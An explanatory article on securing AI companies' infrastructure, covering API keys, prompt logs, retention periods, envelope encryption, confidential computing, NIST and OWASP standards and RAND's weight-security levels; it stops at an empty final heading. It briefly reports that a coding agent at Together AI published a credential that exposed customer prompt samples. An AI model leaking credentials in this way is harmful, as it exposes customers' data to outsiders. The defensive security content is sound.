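# Security of AI company infrastructure: keys, logs and audits

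## What AI companies store, and what keys and logs are

Securing AI company infrastructure means protecting the computers, accounts and stored data that companies use to build AI models and run them for customers. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their own models. Inference providers run models, often trained by others, on their own servers for paying customers. Both kinds of company hold three things worth stealing. Secrets are data, such as passwords, that grant access to a system. Logs are stored records of what a system did, and at an AI company they may include what users typed and what the model answered. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

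The security of an AI company's systems is separate from whether its models refuse harmful requests, though people often call both "AI security". A developer can train a chatbot to turn down every question about weapons and still leave the database of its conversations open to the internet. Refusals come from training and from filters that check each prompt and answer, while the company's systems are protected by encryption, passwords and limits on who can access what. Microsoft makes this distinction when it describes how its cloud service handles prompts. The filters run while the model generates an answer, and other rules govern where copies of the text are stored and which employees can read them. The two subjects do overlap. A thief who runs stolen model weights on a private machine can leave out the filters, and a company that wants to catch misuse has to examine prompts, which often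 means storing them for a while.

### The path of a prompt

Suppose a small software firm sells clinics a tool that summarises doctors' notes, and a large provider's model writes the summaries. For each note, the firm's program sends the provider a request over an encrypted connection. The request contains the text and an API key, a string that identifies the account the program acts for. A gateway, the provider's outermost server, decrypts the request and checks the key, the account's permissions and its credit. Sometimes another company decrypts the request. OpenAI, for example, uses a service from the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests to its regional addresses in the United States and Europe.

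Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes two points further inside the provider's system where machines need the readable text again. The API server splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and the inference server, which holds the model's weights, computes the answer on specialised chips. Anthropic proposes keeping the prompt encrypted everywhere else. A key server would release the decryption key only to a machine that can prove it runs reviewed code, using a measurement of each stage of its start-up. Anthropic presented this as early research. The design itself relies on the firms that rent out the computers to protect the buildings and the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several users.

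After the summary has gone back to the clinic, the provider could delete the note, but several copies may remain. One is in the cache. When many requests begin with the same long text, the provider saves computation by storing the intermediate numbers that the model computed from it. OpenAI may store these numbers, encrypted, on the machines that run the model. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company keeps them only in memory and deletes them soon after the cache period ends. Other copies exist because the customer asked for a feature that needs them, such as resuming a conversation the next day, uploading a file or running a batch of jobs overnight.

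Abuse monitoring creates another copy. By default, OpenAI logs use of its API, and these logs may contain prompts and answers. Microsoft stores a sample of prompts for human review when its system detects signs of abuse. To fetch an entry, a Microsoft reviewer needs its request number, a specially secured workstation and a team manager's approval.

Engineers also like to test new software on real requests. Microsoft offers customers a feature that saves live prompts and answers as test material. After a leak, Faisal (2026) reported in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that Together AI, an inference provider, had kept samples of its customers' prompts in a private repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets.

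Copies of users' data can also end up outside the provider. A model may call a search tool or database that another firm runs, and a customer may send records of each request to an outside service for analytics or evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that the outside firm's retention rules then apply. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), which covers AI chat platforms used by the general public, traces how tracking companies' scripts read a conversation's title from the page, and on some platforms the prompt itself, and send it to the companies' servers. Coding agents, which are models that write and run software on a user's behalf, also leave a copy on the user's computer. Anthropic's agent Claude Code stores session transcripts there in plain text.

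Each copy is stored in its own place and protected separately. The last column gives the usual arrangement, though details vary by company.

| Copy | Where it rests | How long | What opens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache | Memory or local storage of the model servers | Up to 24 hours at OpenAI | Administrator access to the server, plus a decryption key if the cache is encrypted |
| Saved conversations, files and jobs | The provider's storage | Conversations and files until deletion at OpenAI; batch jobs 29 days at Anthropic | The customer's API key or account password |
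| Abuse-monitoring log | A restricted store at the provider | Up to 30 days at OpenAI, with exceptions; up to 2 years for flagged content at Anthropic | A staff login, with approval for each access at Microsoft |
| Test samples | An internal or outside repository | As long as the engineers keep them | The repository's access token |
| Vendor's copy | The vendor's servers | The vendor's own period | The customer's login at the vendor, or a vendor employee's |
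| Coding agent's transcript | The user's computer | Depends on the user's settings | A login to that computer |

A retention period is the time a company keeps data before deleting it, and the main figure a company gives usually has exceptions. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a 30-day limit for prompts that business customers send through the API, except where the law requires otherwise or a customer breaks Anthropic's rules. Anthropic keeps the text of consumer chats flagged by its classifiers for up to 2 years, and the classifiers' scores for up to 7 years. It keeps text submitted with a user's feedback for 5 years.

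Customers can ask for zero data retention, under which a provider does not store prompts and answers after replying, subject to stated exceptions. OpenAI promises in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep nothing after processing a request, except images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic may still keep flagged content, and the arrangement does not cover data used with features such as file storage.

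Since June 2026 Anthropic has also required 30 days' retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks can be detected only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question in the hope that one will work. For the same purpose, OpenAI lets automated systems look for patterns across prompts that the customer stores, and it has been developing a version in which OpenAI stores the text under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Both companies are balancing the risk of misuse against the risk of a leak. All of this information comes from the companies themselves. Microsoft lets approved customers check a setting that shows whether logging for abuse review is off, but the value comes from Microsoft's own system.

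The clinic's note may also pass through more companies than the clinic knows of. Aggregators offer many providers' models through one account and forward each request to one of those providers, and some providers forward it again. Every company on the way can see the whole prompt, as *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains, while a privacy setting binds only the company that receives the request. For example, Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, reported that a breach at Fireworks AI, an inference provider, leaked some AI chats from users of the note-taking product Notion.

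### Kinds of secret and the life of one

People log in with a password and often have to confirm the login on a phone. Programs use API keys instead, and because no one is there to confirm the login, the key alone is normally enough. A thief can therefore use a stolen key until somebody cancels it. A short-lived token does a similar job but expires by itself, often within minutes or hours. Private encryption keys are used to decrypt data or prove a server's identity. A thief who copies an encrypted database gets nothing useful from it without the key, which is why large customers ask to hold the key themselves. Microsoft and Anthropic offer this option for some of their stored data.

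To create a secret, such as a key, a system generates a long random string and an administrator decides what it may do. That decision should follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. An attacker can do less damage with a key that can only send prompts than with one that can also read stored files and create new keys.

Careful companies keep secrets in a secrets manager, an encrypted store that gives each secret to the programs entitled to it. Programmers in a hurry paste secrets into their code instead, so every copy of the code contains them. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) describes a chatbot plugin, active on more than 130 websites, that contacted OpenAI directly from each visitor's browser. Any visitor could therefore read the site owner's API key and spend the owner's credit. A server that logs whole requests may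 also save copies of the keys inside them.

Rotation means replacing a secret with a new one and disabling the old one. It limits how long a thief can use a stolen secret if nobody notices the theft. It is tedious because somebody has to find every program that relies on the old secret before disabling it. Revocation means cancelling a secret without replacing it, and is urgent after a leak. Deleting a leaked key from a web page or code file does not revoke it. Anyone who copied the key can still use it, and code repositories generally keep earlier versions of a file.

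Short-lived tokens spare a company much of this work. sysdesign-wiki's *When an AI agent came knocking* (2026) describes how the monitoring company Datadog replaced the long-lived tokens in its automated GitHub jobs with ones that each job requests as it runs, with only the permissions it needs. Datadog also removed unused secrets across the organisation. An attacker later ran code inside one of those jobs but could only add a harmless change to a throwaway branch, partly because Datadog's rules also barred unreviewed changes to its main code.

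### Why a leaked log can leak further secrets

A search query is a few words long, but a prompt may run to pages because more detail improves the answer. *Penny for Your Prompts* lists medical symptoms, legal situations and money worries among the subjects people include in their prompts. Companies that use OpenAI send it financial records, health data, confidential business plans and unpublished research.

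In a survey reported in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), more than 80 per cent of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. On average, they rated them more sensitive than the contents of emails but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls. These ratings reflect how respondents feel about the conversations and are weak evidence of what a given log contains.

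Logs can contain passwords and keys as well as embarrassing material. Programmers who want help with a fault paste in the code, the error message and the settings file, which may include a password. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) includes examples from real sessions that had ended up online. In one, the user had put an API key into the chat, and in another, the user had supplied an access token so that the model could build a software system. A log of such sessions contains keys to other companies' systems, which the provider cannot revoke because it did not issue them.

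According to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*, an outsider downloaded Together AI's prompt samples and then tested secrets found in them. The affected users had to learn of the leak before they could cancel those secrets.

### What is different about an AI company

Most of the above, except the weights, applies in some form to any firm that runs software for others. The weights are files that take months of work and a very large computing bill to produce, and a competitor who obtained them could offer the same model at almost no extra cost. Their size makes them slower to steal. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. A thief could copy it out in under three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need more than eleven days if outgoing traffic were capped at one megabyte a second. Anthropic has named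 a limit on outgoing traffic from the servers that hold readable weights as a possible safeguard. Such a limit would not stop the theft of an API key, which is only a hundred or so characters long.

The weights must also be on the hardware that runs the model, and much of that hardware belongs to other companies. According to Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), the weights change constantly during training and stay on a few closely managed clusters. Once the model is in service, its developer copies the finished weights to many rented machines, where they remain in the chips' memory for as long as the service runs. The developer controls the software on those machines, but not the building, the cables or the other customers' machines. *CloakLM*, their paper, describes three ways an attacker could reach the weights: through another customer's machine on the same network, through another customer's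 chip on the same high-speed connection, or by attaching a probe to the hardware. The paper bases this on attacks that researchers have demonstrated, and does not report a theft of a commercial model by these routes.

Research habits add to the exposure. Staff share datasets and try new tools quickly, and each tool that connects to the company's data needs its own token. Coding agents now do part of this work, and they need credentials to fetch data or publish code. They can leak these credentials, as people can. Faisal reports that a coding agent at Together AI published the credential that gave access to the prompt samples.

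### Attackers and harms

Opportunists take whatever is left exposed, for example by searching public code for keys and trying each one. The anoni.net article on OpenRouter's providers describes sellers in an inference marketplace, apparently individuals on home internet connections, who tried logins they found in other people's prompts, one at a time. Criminal groups are better organised, and can sell stolen access or demand money for not publishing what they took. Insiders, such as employees and contractors, start with a valid login, so encryption and passwords do little to stop them. A company has to rely instead on narrow permissions and on access records that the person viewing the data cannot alter. Anthropic keeps such records for the prompts it retains.

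States have the most patience and money of any attacker, and can combine hacking with recruited insiders and tampered equipment. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) gathered the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields, who ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states as the top priority. The ranking is expert judgement, not a count of attacks, and some of the authors disclose that they work for a firm that sells security assessments to AI developers. RAND, a research institute that took part in the work, grades the protection of weights from SL1 to SL5 by the attacker it can withstand.

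The type of theft determines how the victim discovers it and what the victim can still do about it. If an attacker uses a stolen key to access a paid service, the charges appear on the victim's bill, and revoking the key stops them. Copying data or model weights leaves the originals in place, so the theft may go unnoticed for months, and the victim cannot recover the copies. A customer's API key ordinarily lets its holder query the model and sometimes read the customer's stored data, but it does not give access to the weight files. To copy the weights, an attacker needs a staff member's access, a way into the machines that run the model, or a flaw in the systems between them.

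## Standards for protecting keys and logs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance for programmers, have written detailed instructions for handling secrets and logs. Most of this guidance covers software in general, but it helps in judging whether a company that lost a key or exposed a log had taken ordinary care. NIST's main catalogue, SP 800-53, is a set of numbered requirements, called controls, that US federal agencies must apply and private companies can choose to apply. OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) is a checklist with three levels of strictness, and developers pick a level based on how sensitive their data is.

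### Rules for keys

Two controls in SP 800-53 deal with secrets, and *Secret Management*, arc42's guide for software architects, cites both. IA-5 covers authenticators, which are whatever a person or program presents to prove its identity, such as a password or API key. An organisation must protect authenticators from disclosure, replace the defaults on new equipment, and have a procedure for lost or stolen ones. An optional addition to IA-5 prohibits storing unencrypted passwords and keys in programs. The chatbot plugin that exposed site owners' OpenAI keys to every visitor would violate this rule.

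SC-12 requires an organisation to set rules for generating, distributing, storing, accessing and destroying encryption keys. An API key is a credential, not an encryption key. The provider's server checks it against a list of accounts, so a thief can use it only while the server accepts it. Nobody can cancel a stolen encryption key, so the thief can keep using it to decrypt any data they have already copied.

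A separate NIST standard, SP 800-57, covers encryption keys. It generally allows each key only one purpose, such as encrypting data or signing software. This limits the damage from a theft and avoids conflicts over when to destroy the key. For example, a company must keep a decryption key for as long as it needs the old data, but it should destroy a signing key at the end of its term so that nobody can steal it later and forge signatures.

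NIST also suggests how long a company should use each type of key. The second column gives examples of where an AI company might use such keys.

| Type of key | Example | Time in use | Extra time for decrypting old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-encryption key, large volumes in a short time | Encrypting a busy prompt log | About a day or a week | Up to 3 years |
| Data-encryption key, smaller volumes | Encrypting a little-used archive | Up to 2 years | Up to 3 years |
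| Key that encrypts a small number of other keys | Protecting the keys to stored files | Up to 2 years | Up to 3 years |
| Private authentication key | Proving a server's identity | 1 to 2 years | None |
| Private signature key | Signing a software release | 1 to 3 years | None |

Recommended key lifetimes are rough guides. Short lifetimes generally improve security, but NIST warns that frequent changes can increase the risk of exposure where people distribute keys by hand. Replacing the key to a very large database may also require decrypting and re-encrypting all of it. With strong encryption, an attacker can usually get a key more easily by breaking into the system that holds it than by attacking the mathematics, so the storage of keys deserves at least as much attention as their length. NIST's draft revision of *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025) covers storage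 more fully and adds algorithms designed to resist quantum computers.

### Vaults and hardware security modules

OWASP Cornucopia's *Secret Management* reproduces two requirements from version 4 of the ASVS, both of which apply at the two stricter levels. Developers must use a secrets manager, which many engineers call a vault, or something similar to create, store, control and destroy secrets. They must also keep encryption keys away from the application, which instead sends data to an isolated module that encrypts or decrypts it and returns the result.

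A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that encrypts and decrypts data internally and never releases the key. An intruder who takes over the application can use the module to decrypt records, but only until the company shuts them out. If the key were stored in an ordinary file, the intruder could copy it and continue decrypting stolen records elsewhere.

The vault's contents also need encryption, and the master key that decrypts them needs protection. An early draft of OWASP's *Secrets Management Cheat Sheet* recommends a hardware security module for this key. Companies typically also split the key among several employees so that, for example, any three of five can reconstruct it. This prevents one dishonest employee from opening the vault alone and lets the company recover the key if someone falls ill.

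A program also needs to prove its identity to the vault. If it uses a password, the company has to hide that password too. Cloud companies can solve this by identifying the machine themselves. Microsoft's *Secrets Rotation* describes managed identities, which its cloud service Azure issues to individual resources such as servers. Programmers do not have to rotate these identities or store them on their computers or in their code. Microsoft recommends keys and other stored secrets only where managed identities are unavailable.

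### Limiting what a stolen key can do

The University of Illinois' *Secret Management Resources for Software Developers* recommends "issuing less dangerous secrets", a good description of least privilege. *Handling secrets*, from the UK tax authority HMRC, recommends giving each service its own secrets, with different ones for testing and live use. HMRC can then replace a leaked secret without interrupting every service at once.

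Companies need to keep track of which keys exist as well as limit what each key can do. OWASP's 2025 ranking covers risks from the accounts and secrets that programs use, and is available in translation as *OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10 ja*. It puts improper offboarding first, which means leaving credentials active after the program or person that needed them has gone. Leaked secrets rank second, excessive privileges fifth and long-lived secrets seventh.

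A spending limit is also useful on keys for AI models, because every request costs money. A thief who ran up $500 an hour on a stolen key would spend $360,000 in 30 days. With a monthly limit of $2,000, the provider would refuse further requests after four hours. The owner's program would stop working too, so a company has to set the limit high enough for a busy month. The limit does little to protect stored data, since downloading old files may cost almost nothing.

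A short lifetime limits the damage in a different way. An attacker can use a stolen secret until it expires or until the company detects the theft and revokes it, whichever comes first:

Time available to the attacker = the shorter of the secret's remaining lifetime and the time to detection

If a company takes 30 days to detect a stolen credential, an attacker can use a permanent key for all 30 days but a one-hour token for at most an hour. Replacing keys every 90 days helps much less than using one-hour tokens. An attacker who steals a 90-day key at a random point in its life can use it for 25 days on average, only five fewer than a permanent key. This is because there is a two-in-three chance that the key has more than 30 days left, so it works until the theft is detected. Otherwise, it lasts another 15 days on average.

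The calculation holds only if the attacker cannot obtain another token. An attacker who controls the server that requests new tokens can get a new one every hour until somebody notices. An hour may also be long enough to do most of the harm. A month of prompts might fill 120 gigabytes, which an attacker could copy in 20 minutes at 100 megabytes a second.

Short lifetimes also have practical drawbacks. An engineer at Amazon's cloud business argues in *rules of credentials (thread)* that a secret that lasts a year gives little protection, but one that lasts a few hours may interrupt the service by expiring before a program renews it. Amazon uses very short-lived credentials, but the engineer considers logging and revocation necessary whatever the lifetime. A company can't notice that a stranger has a credential unless it can see where the credential is being used.

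After a secret leaks, the company should revoke it, as DZone's *The Art of Protecting Secrets* stresses. Companies often miss this step. GitGuardian, a firm that searches for leaked secrets, found that 64 per cent of credentials that were valid when they leaked in 2022 still worked in January 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026).

Scanning code before publication can prevent some leaks. Many providers start their API keys with a recognisable sequence of characters, so a scanner can search each change for it and block publication if it finds a match. The scanner can run on the programmer's computer or on the site that hosts the code. Scanning on the hosting site is harder to bypass, but by then the secret has already left the programmer's computer. Ordinary passwords have no fixed form, so scanners miss some of them and raise false alarms over harmless text.

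### What belongs in a log

Under the audit controls in SP 800-53, known as the AU family, an organisation must decide which events to record, and each entry must show what happened, when and where, and who or what was involved. In *V16*, the logging chapter of ASVS 5.0, OWASP also asks developers to synchronise their servers' clocks, because otherwise investigators may put an attacker's steps in the wrong order. OWASP's *Logging Cheat Sheet* advises developers to avoid logging too much or too little, and to judge the right amount by the log's purpose.

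An AI provider can record the account, model, time and length of each prompt without storing its text. These records are enough to bill customers or notice a sudden tenfold increase in a key's use, but not to find out whether a user was asking for help with a cyberattack.

Secrets should stay out of logs. Version 4 of the ASVS, summarised in the *OWASP Annotated Application Security Verification Standard*, bars logging credentials and payment details. It allows session tokens, which keep a user logged in, to be logged only as hashes. A hash is a fixed-length string calculated from the token, and it is practically impossible to reverse if the token is long and random. The same token always produces the same hash, so investigators can follow a session through the log, but a thief cannot use the hash to log in. OWASP's more recent wording in *V16* bases the rule on how much protection each kind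 of data needs, and gives credentials as an example of data a company may have to leave out.

The UK Home Office's *Securing application logging* tells programmers to keep all personal information out of logs. It also warns against logging whole objects, the bundles of data that programs pass around, because they may contain secrets or personal details that the programmer did not mean to record.

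A log of prompts cannot meet the Home Office's rule because people type personal information into prompts. The company should therefore treat stored prompts as a database of sensitive records and keep them separate from the logs that engineers read every day.

A provider can remove many secrets from text as it enters the log store. A filter searches for known key formats and replaces each match with a label such as "API key removed". The Open Source Security Foundation shows this kind of filter in a programming example but prefers a version that never sends the password to the log. A provider can do that with its own passwords, but not with ones that users paste into prompts. A filter might catch a cloud company's API key but miss a password described in ordinary words, such as "the password is the name of our first office".

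A user can also add false entries to a log through a prompt. In a simple log with one entry per line, they could do this by typing a line break followed by a realistic time and account name. OWASP's *CRV2 LoggingCode* recommends removing or encoding such characters. Long prompts contain many line breaks, so an AI company needs to encode them rather than remove them to keep the text intact.

### Who can read or change a log

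Reyes points out in *Keeping Secrets Out of Logs* that a company may encrypt its database and restrict access to it, then bypass those protections by copying the same data into a log. Logs spread easily because engineers, analysts and outside monitoring services all have reasons to read them. OWASP's *V16* asks developers to list every place where an application sends logs, and to send them nowhere else. If Together AI had applied this rule to its prompt samples, it would have had to list the Hugging Face repository where it kept them, and somebody might have questioned that choice.

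Control AU-9 in SP 800-53 requires organisations to protect audit records from unauthorised access, changes and deletion. If a server's log is stored only on that server, an intruder who controls it can erase the evidence. *Security Logging and Monitoring Failures*, a copy of OWASP guidance, lists logs "only stored locally" as a common failing. The usual remedy is to send each entry straight to a separate system. OWASP recommends putting logs in read-only storage as soon as possible, and OWASP Cornucopia's *Security Logging and Monitoring Failures* suggests database tables that accept new entries but do not let anyone alter old ones.

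A company can make tampering easier to detect by including in each log entry a hash of the previous one. Anyone who changes an old entry then has to recalculate every later hash to hide the change. If the company regularly sends the latest hash to an outside party, an insider cannot rewrite earlier entries without creating a mismatch with the hash that party holds.

Companies also need to keep different customers' prompts separate. Many store them in the same database and label each record with an account number. Every search must then check that the person searching is allowed to see that account, and a programmer who forgets this check in one place can expose every customer's records. Separate databases reduce this risk but cost more to run. Encrypting each customer's records with a different key in a shared database falls between the two in risk and cost.

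### How envelope encryption works

Envelope encryption uses a data key to encrypt records and a master key to encrypt the data key. For example, a provider might create a new data key each day for each customer and keep the master key in a key service backed by a hardware security module.

1. The logging program asks the key service for a data key. The service generates a random one and returns it in two forms, one readable and one encrypted with the master key.
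2. The program encrypts that customer's prompts with the readable data key.
3. It saves the encrypted data key and erases the readable one from memory at the end of the day.
4. When an authorised employee wants to read a prompt, the program sends the encrypted data key back to the key service. The service checks the employee's permission, records the request and decrypts the data key.
5. The program uses the data key to decrypt the prompt, then erases the readable key again.
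6. When the retention period ends, the company destroys every copy of the data key. Nobody can then read that day's prompts, even if encrypted copies survive in old backups.

In this context, engineers usually say "master key" for what SP 800-57 calls a "key-wrapping key". NIST uses "master key" for a key from which a program derives other keys.

With this arrangement, the provider can replace the master key by re-encrypting only the data keys. For 1,000 customers and 30 days of logs, that means re-encrypting 30,000 data keys, which take up about a megabyte, instead of 120 gigabytes of prompts.

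Prompts can remain readable after the company destroys their data key. If the company stores the encrypted data keys beside the prompts, its backups will contain both, and the master key will still decrypt the data keys. The company needs to keep the data keys in a separate store whose backups are kept only for a short time. NIST also cautions that simply deleting a key may leave traces of it in storage or memory. Destroying the key also has no effect on prompts that an engineer has exported to a spreadsheet.

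Envelope encryption protects against someone who steals a disk or copies the database files. It does little against a thief who has an employee's valid login to the log system, because the key service will decrypt records for anyone using that login. A company that says it "encrypts data at rest" has therefore not said who can have the data decrypted.

### How long to keep prompts

A shorter retention period reduces the number of prompts that an intruder can steal. A service that stores a million prompts a day has 30 million at any time if it keeps them for 30 days, and 7 million if it keeps them for seven. This counts only what an intruder finds on arrival. An intruder who stays can also copy each day's new prompts:

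Prompts exposed = prompts per day × (days of retention + days of access)

The following table combines this with the earlier example, in which the company takes 30 days to detect a stolen secret. It assumes that the secret gives access to the whole prompt store and that the thief copies everything.

| Stolen secret | 30 days' retention | 7 days' retention |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent key | 60 million prompts | 37 million prompts |
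| One-hour token | About 30 million | About 7 million |

Cutting retention to seven days reduces the loss by more than 75% if the thief has access for an hour, but by less than 40% if the thief has access for a month. Companies need to detect intruders quickly to get the full benefit of deleting data early.

OWASP's *A09:2021 Security Logging and Monitoring Failures* (2021) recommends keeping records of failed logins and similar events long enough for delayed forensic analysis. It describes a system with no logging or monitoring, where a breach could have continued for more than seven years. If a company takes 30 days to notice an intruder but keeps its access records for only seven days, its investigators cannot see what happened in the first 23 days. The company may then have to tell every customer that their data could have leaked.

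A company can partly resolve this conflict by keeping its access log longer than its prompts. Investigators of a break-in mainly need to know which account opened which records, so the company could keep the log for a year and delete the prompts after a week. The log still reveals details such as when customers were active, but it is much less sensitive than the prompts.

The conflict is harder to avoid when a company wants to detect misuse of the model, because the evidence is in the prompts. Anthropic requires 30-day retention for its most capable models for this reason. A company could scan prompts on arrival and keep only suspicious ones, or keep a classifier's score and delete the text. Either choice protects most users' privacy, but if analysts discover a new attack a month later, they cannot search the deleted prompts for earlier uses of it.

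NIST's guide to log management, SP 800-92, distinguishes between routinely storing logs for a set time (retention) and keeping particular logs longer because they may matter to an investigation (preservation). A company that suspects a break-in can preserve the affected accounts' logs and continue deleting everyone else's. Laws and court orders can also override its normal schedule.

Nobody should be able to delete entries from an append-only log, which is a problem if a company needs to remove old data. NSA, CISA and the FBI address a similar problem with training data in *AI Data Security* (2025). They recommend an append-only, signed database where feasible but accept that its owner may need to delete old material. With envelope encryption, a company can destroy the key that makes an entry readable and leave the encrypted entry in place, so that the chain of hashes still matches.

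### Zero data retention

Zero data retention reduces the number of days in the calculation above to zero for the prompts it covers, so an intruder who reaches the provider's storage finds none of them. The provider can still keep a billing record of the account, the time and the number of tokens.

Companies that offer zero data retention may still store some prompts under exceptions, such as those that OpenAI and Anthropic make for flagged content. In 2025, Google's documentation for its Vertex AI cloud service listed several steps customers had to take for zero retention, including turning off a cache that held prompts in memory for up to 24 hours and requesting an exemption from abuse logging. Letting the model use Google Search ended zero retention, because Google then kept the prompt and answer for 30 days and customers could not turn this storage off.

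Providers also have to prevent accidental copies. A program that crashes may write the request it was handling into an error log, and a temporary debugging tool may save live traffic. Customers cannot observe any of this, so they have to rely on the contract, and perhaps on an audit report such as SOC 2 or an ISO 27001 certificate if the auditor examined the relevant systems.

Even with zero data retention, an intruder on the right server could read new prompts while the model processes them, even though the server deletes each one seconds later. Customers may also keep copies in their own logs, which a zero-retention agreement with the AI provider does not cover.

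### Confidential computing

In *AI Data Security*, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain advise organisations to encrypt data during processing as well as in storage and in transit. They also recommend secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that other software on the machine cannot read. Using enclaves to protect data during processing is called confidential computing.

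The processor encrypts whatever it writes to memory and decrypts it only inside the chip. The company that owns the computer, and the hypervisor that divides it among customers, can access only the encrypted data. AI models run mostly on graphics chips, so those chips and their connection to the main processor need the same protection.

The user also needs to know what program the protected machine is running. When the machine starts, its hardware calculates a hash of the software and signs it with a key built into the chip. The user's program checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a trusted version. If both checks pass, it encrypts the prompt so that only the protected machine can decrypt it. If somebody has added code that saves prompts, the hash will differ and the user's program will not send the prompt.

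Microsoft has rented out confidential machines with Nvidia's H100 AI chips since 2024. That same year, Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute, a related design for AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes the server software for outside researchers to inspect, and a user's device sends requests only to servers that can prove they run a published version. Google announced a comparable service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Anthropic's early design for keeping prompts encrypted follows the same approach.

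These systems protect prompts from the owner of the machine better than a contract does, but they depend on the approved software and the chip being trustworthy. If the approved program saves prompts, its hash will still match, and the user will receive no warning unless somebody has read the code. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached a device, built from parts costing less than $1,000, to a server's memory and extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD systems. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. The attack requires physical access to a server, so data centres still need guards and locks.

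Confidential computing also makes it harder for a provider to look for misuse. The provider could run its classifiers inside the protected machine and output only a score, or release only flagged prompts. Users would then have to trust the rules for releasing a prompt, and they could check those rules only if the provider published them.

### Guidance written for AI systems

*AI Data Security*, published by NSA, CISA and FBI, advises organisations to give an AI system's output the same security classification as its input. A summary of a patient's notes, for example, should have the same protection as the notes. A company that protects its stored prompts therefore should not keep the model's answers in a less secure log. The agencies also recommend using certified storage devices and securely erasing drives before reusing them.

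Most of the agencies' detailed advice concerns other dangers: unreliable sources of training data, deliberate tampering with that data, and changes over time that make a model less accurate. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, addresses the guidance to defence contractors, owners of national security systems, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, which are mainly users of AI. A company such as OpenAI or Together AI can apply much of the advice, but the agencies did not write it as a standard for AI providers.

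NIST has been developing control overlays for AI systems. An overlay is a selection of controls from SP 800-53, with changes and explanations for a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* sets out plans for five. Two are for AI agents, one is for generative AI such as chatbots, one is for AI developers, and one is for predictive AI, which estimates things like the chance that a customer will repay a loan. The project had "AI" in its name until October 2026, when NIST changed it to comply with an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead.

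Progress has been slow. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and aimed to release a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began that October. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI and asked for comments (NIST, 2026). The outline was still the latest document on the project's page when NIST updated the page on 20 October 2026, after the fiscal year had ended.

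The overlay for developers would be the most useful for judging companies that train large models. NIST (2025) proposed linking SP 800-53 to its advice on writing AI software securely and its draft guidance on preventing misuse of powerful models. The project's stated scope includes model weights and training data. Even when the project is finished, companies will be free to choose which of NIST's suggestions to adopt, if any.

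## Security levels and legal duties for AI developers

The standards for keys and logs apply to banks and hospitals as well as to AI companies like OpenAI. Since 2024, researchers and lawmakers have also written security rules for AI developers, mostly to protect model weights. Some of these rules list measures a company should take. Others let the company write its own security plan but require it to publish and follow that plan.

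### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the class of attacker that a developer can probably stop. The researchers interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and 14 senior staff at leading AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. With the experts' help, they scored how likely each of five classes of attacker would be to succeed with each method. A defence generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use the method it blocks. Eight of the methods are probably feasible only for states, so the defences against them appear only at the top two levels.

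| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of required measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication; least privilege; a log of access to sensitive data |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or look for any easy target | Weights kept only on servers; encryption keys in a key management system; outside security reviews |
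| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying difficult; approval by several people for sensitive actions; decoys to catch intruders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight servers; confidential computing; vetting of investors |
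| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when serving customers; mathematical verification of key hardware; software made in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. An attacker who finds a flaw in one layer then still has to get through the others.

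SL2 does not cover insiders, so a company could meet it in full and still have little protection against an engineer who decides to sell the weights. A company's level also depends on its least protected copy of the weights. Guards at the main data centre do not protect a copy that a researcher leaves on an ordinary server.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most. RAND says the levels are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, so a company that claims to have reached SL3 is giving its own opinion unless it names somebody who checked.

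The levels apply only to weights. Some of the measures, such as least privilege, also protect customers' prompts, but a company could reach SL3 and still leave a database of chats open to the internet. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the scale to the research know-how that makes models better. This know-how is harder to protect than weights because an employee can pass on some of it in a short conversation.

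### Defining level 5

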